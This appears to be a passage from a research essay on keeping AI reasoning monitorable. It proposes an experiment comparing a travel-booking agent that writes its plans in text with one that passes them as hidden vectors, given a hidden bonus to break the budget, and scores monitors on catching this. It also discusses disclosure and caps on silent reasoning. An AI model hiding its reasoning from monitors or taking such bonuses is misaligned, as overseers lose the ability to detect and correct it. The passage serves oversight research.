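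Developers could also disclose an upper bound on opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can perform between readable points. Pachocki's "factor of two" is a partial disclosure of this kind. It would be more useful if the baseline were Astra's immediate predecessors instead of GPT-4, because developers' recent experience with monitoring comes from those newer models.

Outsiders need access to tests as well as figures. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's test suite, along with code for scoring the results. Other groups can now run these tests if a developer lets them see the full chain of thought.

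Some people argue that no company should take even a small step that trades monitorability for performance, because a norm with exceptions would soon collapse. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes a related argument, based on accountability, that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

Deciding what to limit is difficult. A ban on looping would miss an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers, which can do as many sequential steps between tokens as a looped one. A cap on depth would treat both alike, but better pretraining could still improve silent reasoning. A cap on performance without text would cover all three causes, but it could also limit general capability. Disclosure avoids this problem and would show which cause matters most, though it wouldn't remove the competitive pressure to hide more reasoning.

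### How to measure the loss

No existing measurement compares a written plan with a hidden one while keeping the rest of the system the same. Researchers could do this by building two versions of the Lisbon agent that differ only in what the planner sends its executor. The planner would send written subgoals in the first version and a vector in the second. The two agents should book trips equally well, because clumsy mistakes would make the less capable one easier to catch.

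The researchers would then give both agents a reason to misbehave, such as a hidden bonus for choosing a hotel that breaks the budget, and record the runs in which they did. They would give one monitor only the agents' actions, and another both the actions and the plans. The first agent's plan would be provided as text, and the second's would be extracted with the best available probes and decoders.

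OpenAI's test suite scores a monitor by g-mean², which is the share of bad runs it flags multiplied by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears no good runs.

Suppose both agents score 0.40 when the monitor sees only their actions. The first agent's score rises to 0.72 when the monitor can also read its written subgoals, and the second's rises to 0.50 when the monitor can use probes and decoders. Hiding the plan would then lower the score by 0.22 on this task. Only alarms raised before the payment should count, since a plan is worth reading largely because it allows early intervention.

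The researchers should repeat the test after further reinforcement learning that rewards only successful bookings. If the written plans became less informative and the gap closed, keeping plans in text would offer little lasting protection. If the gap remained, developers could estimate how much oversight they would lose by moving plans into vectors and weigh that loss against any gain in speed or accuracy.
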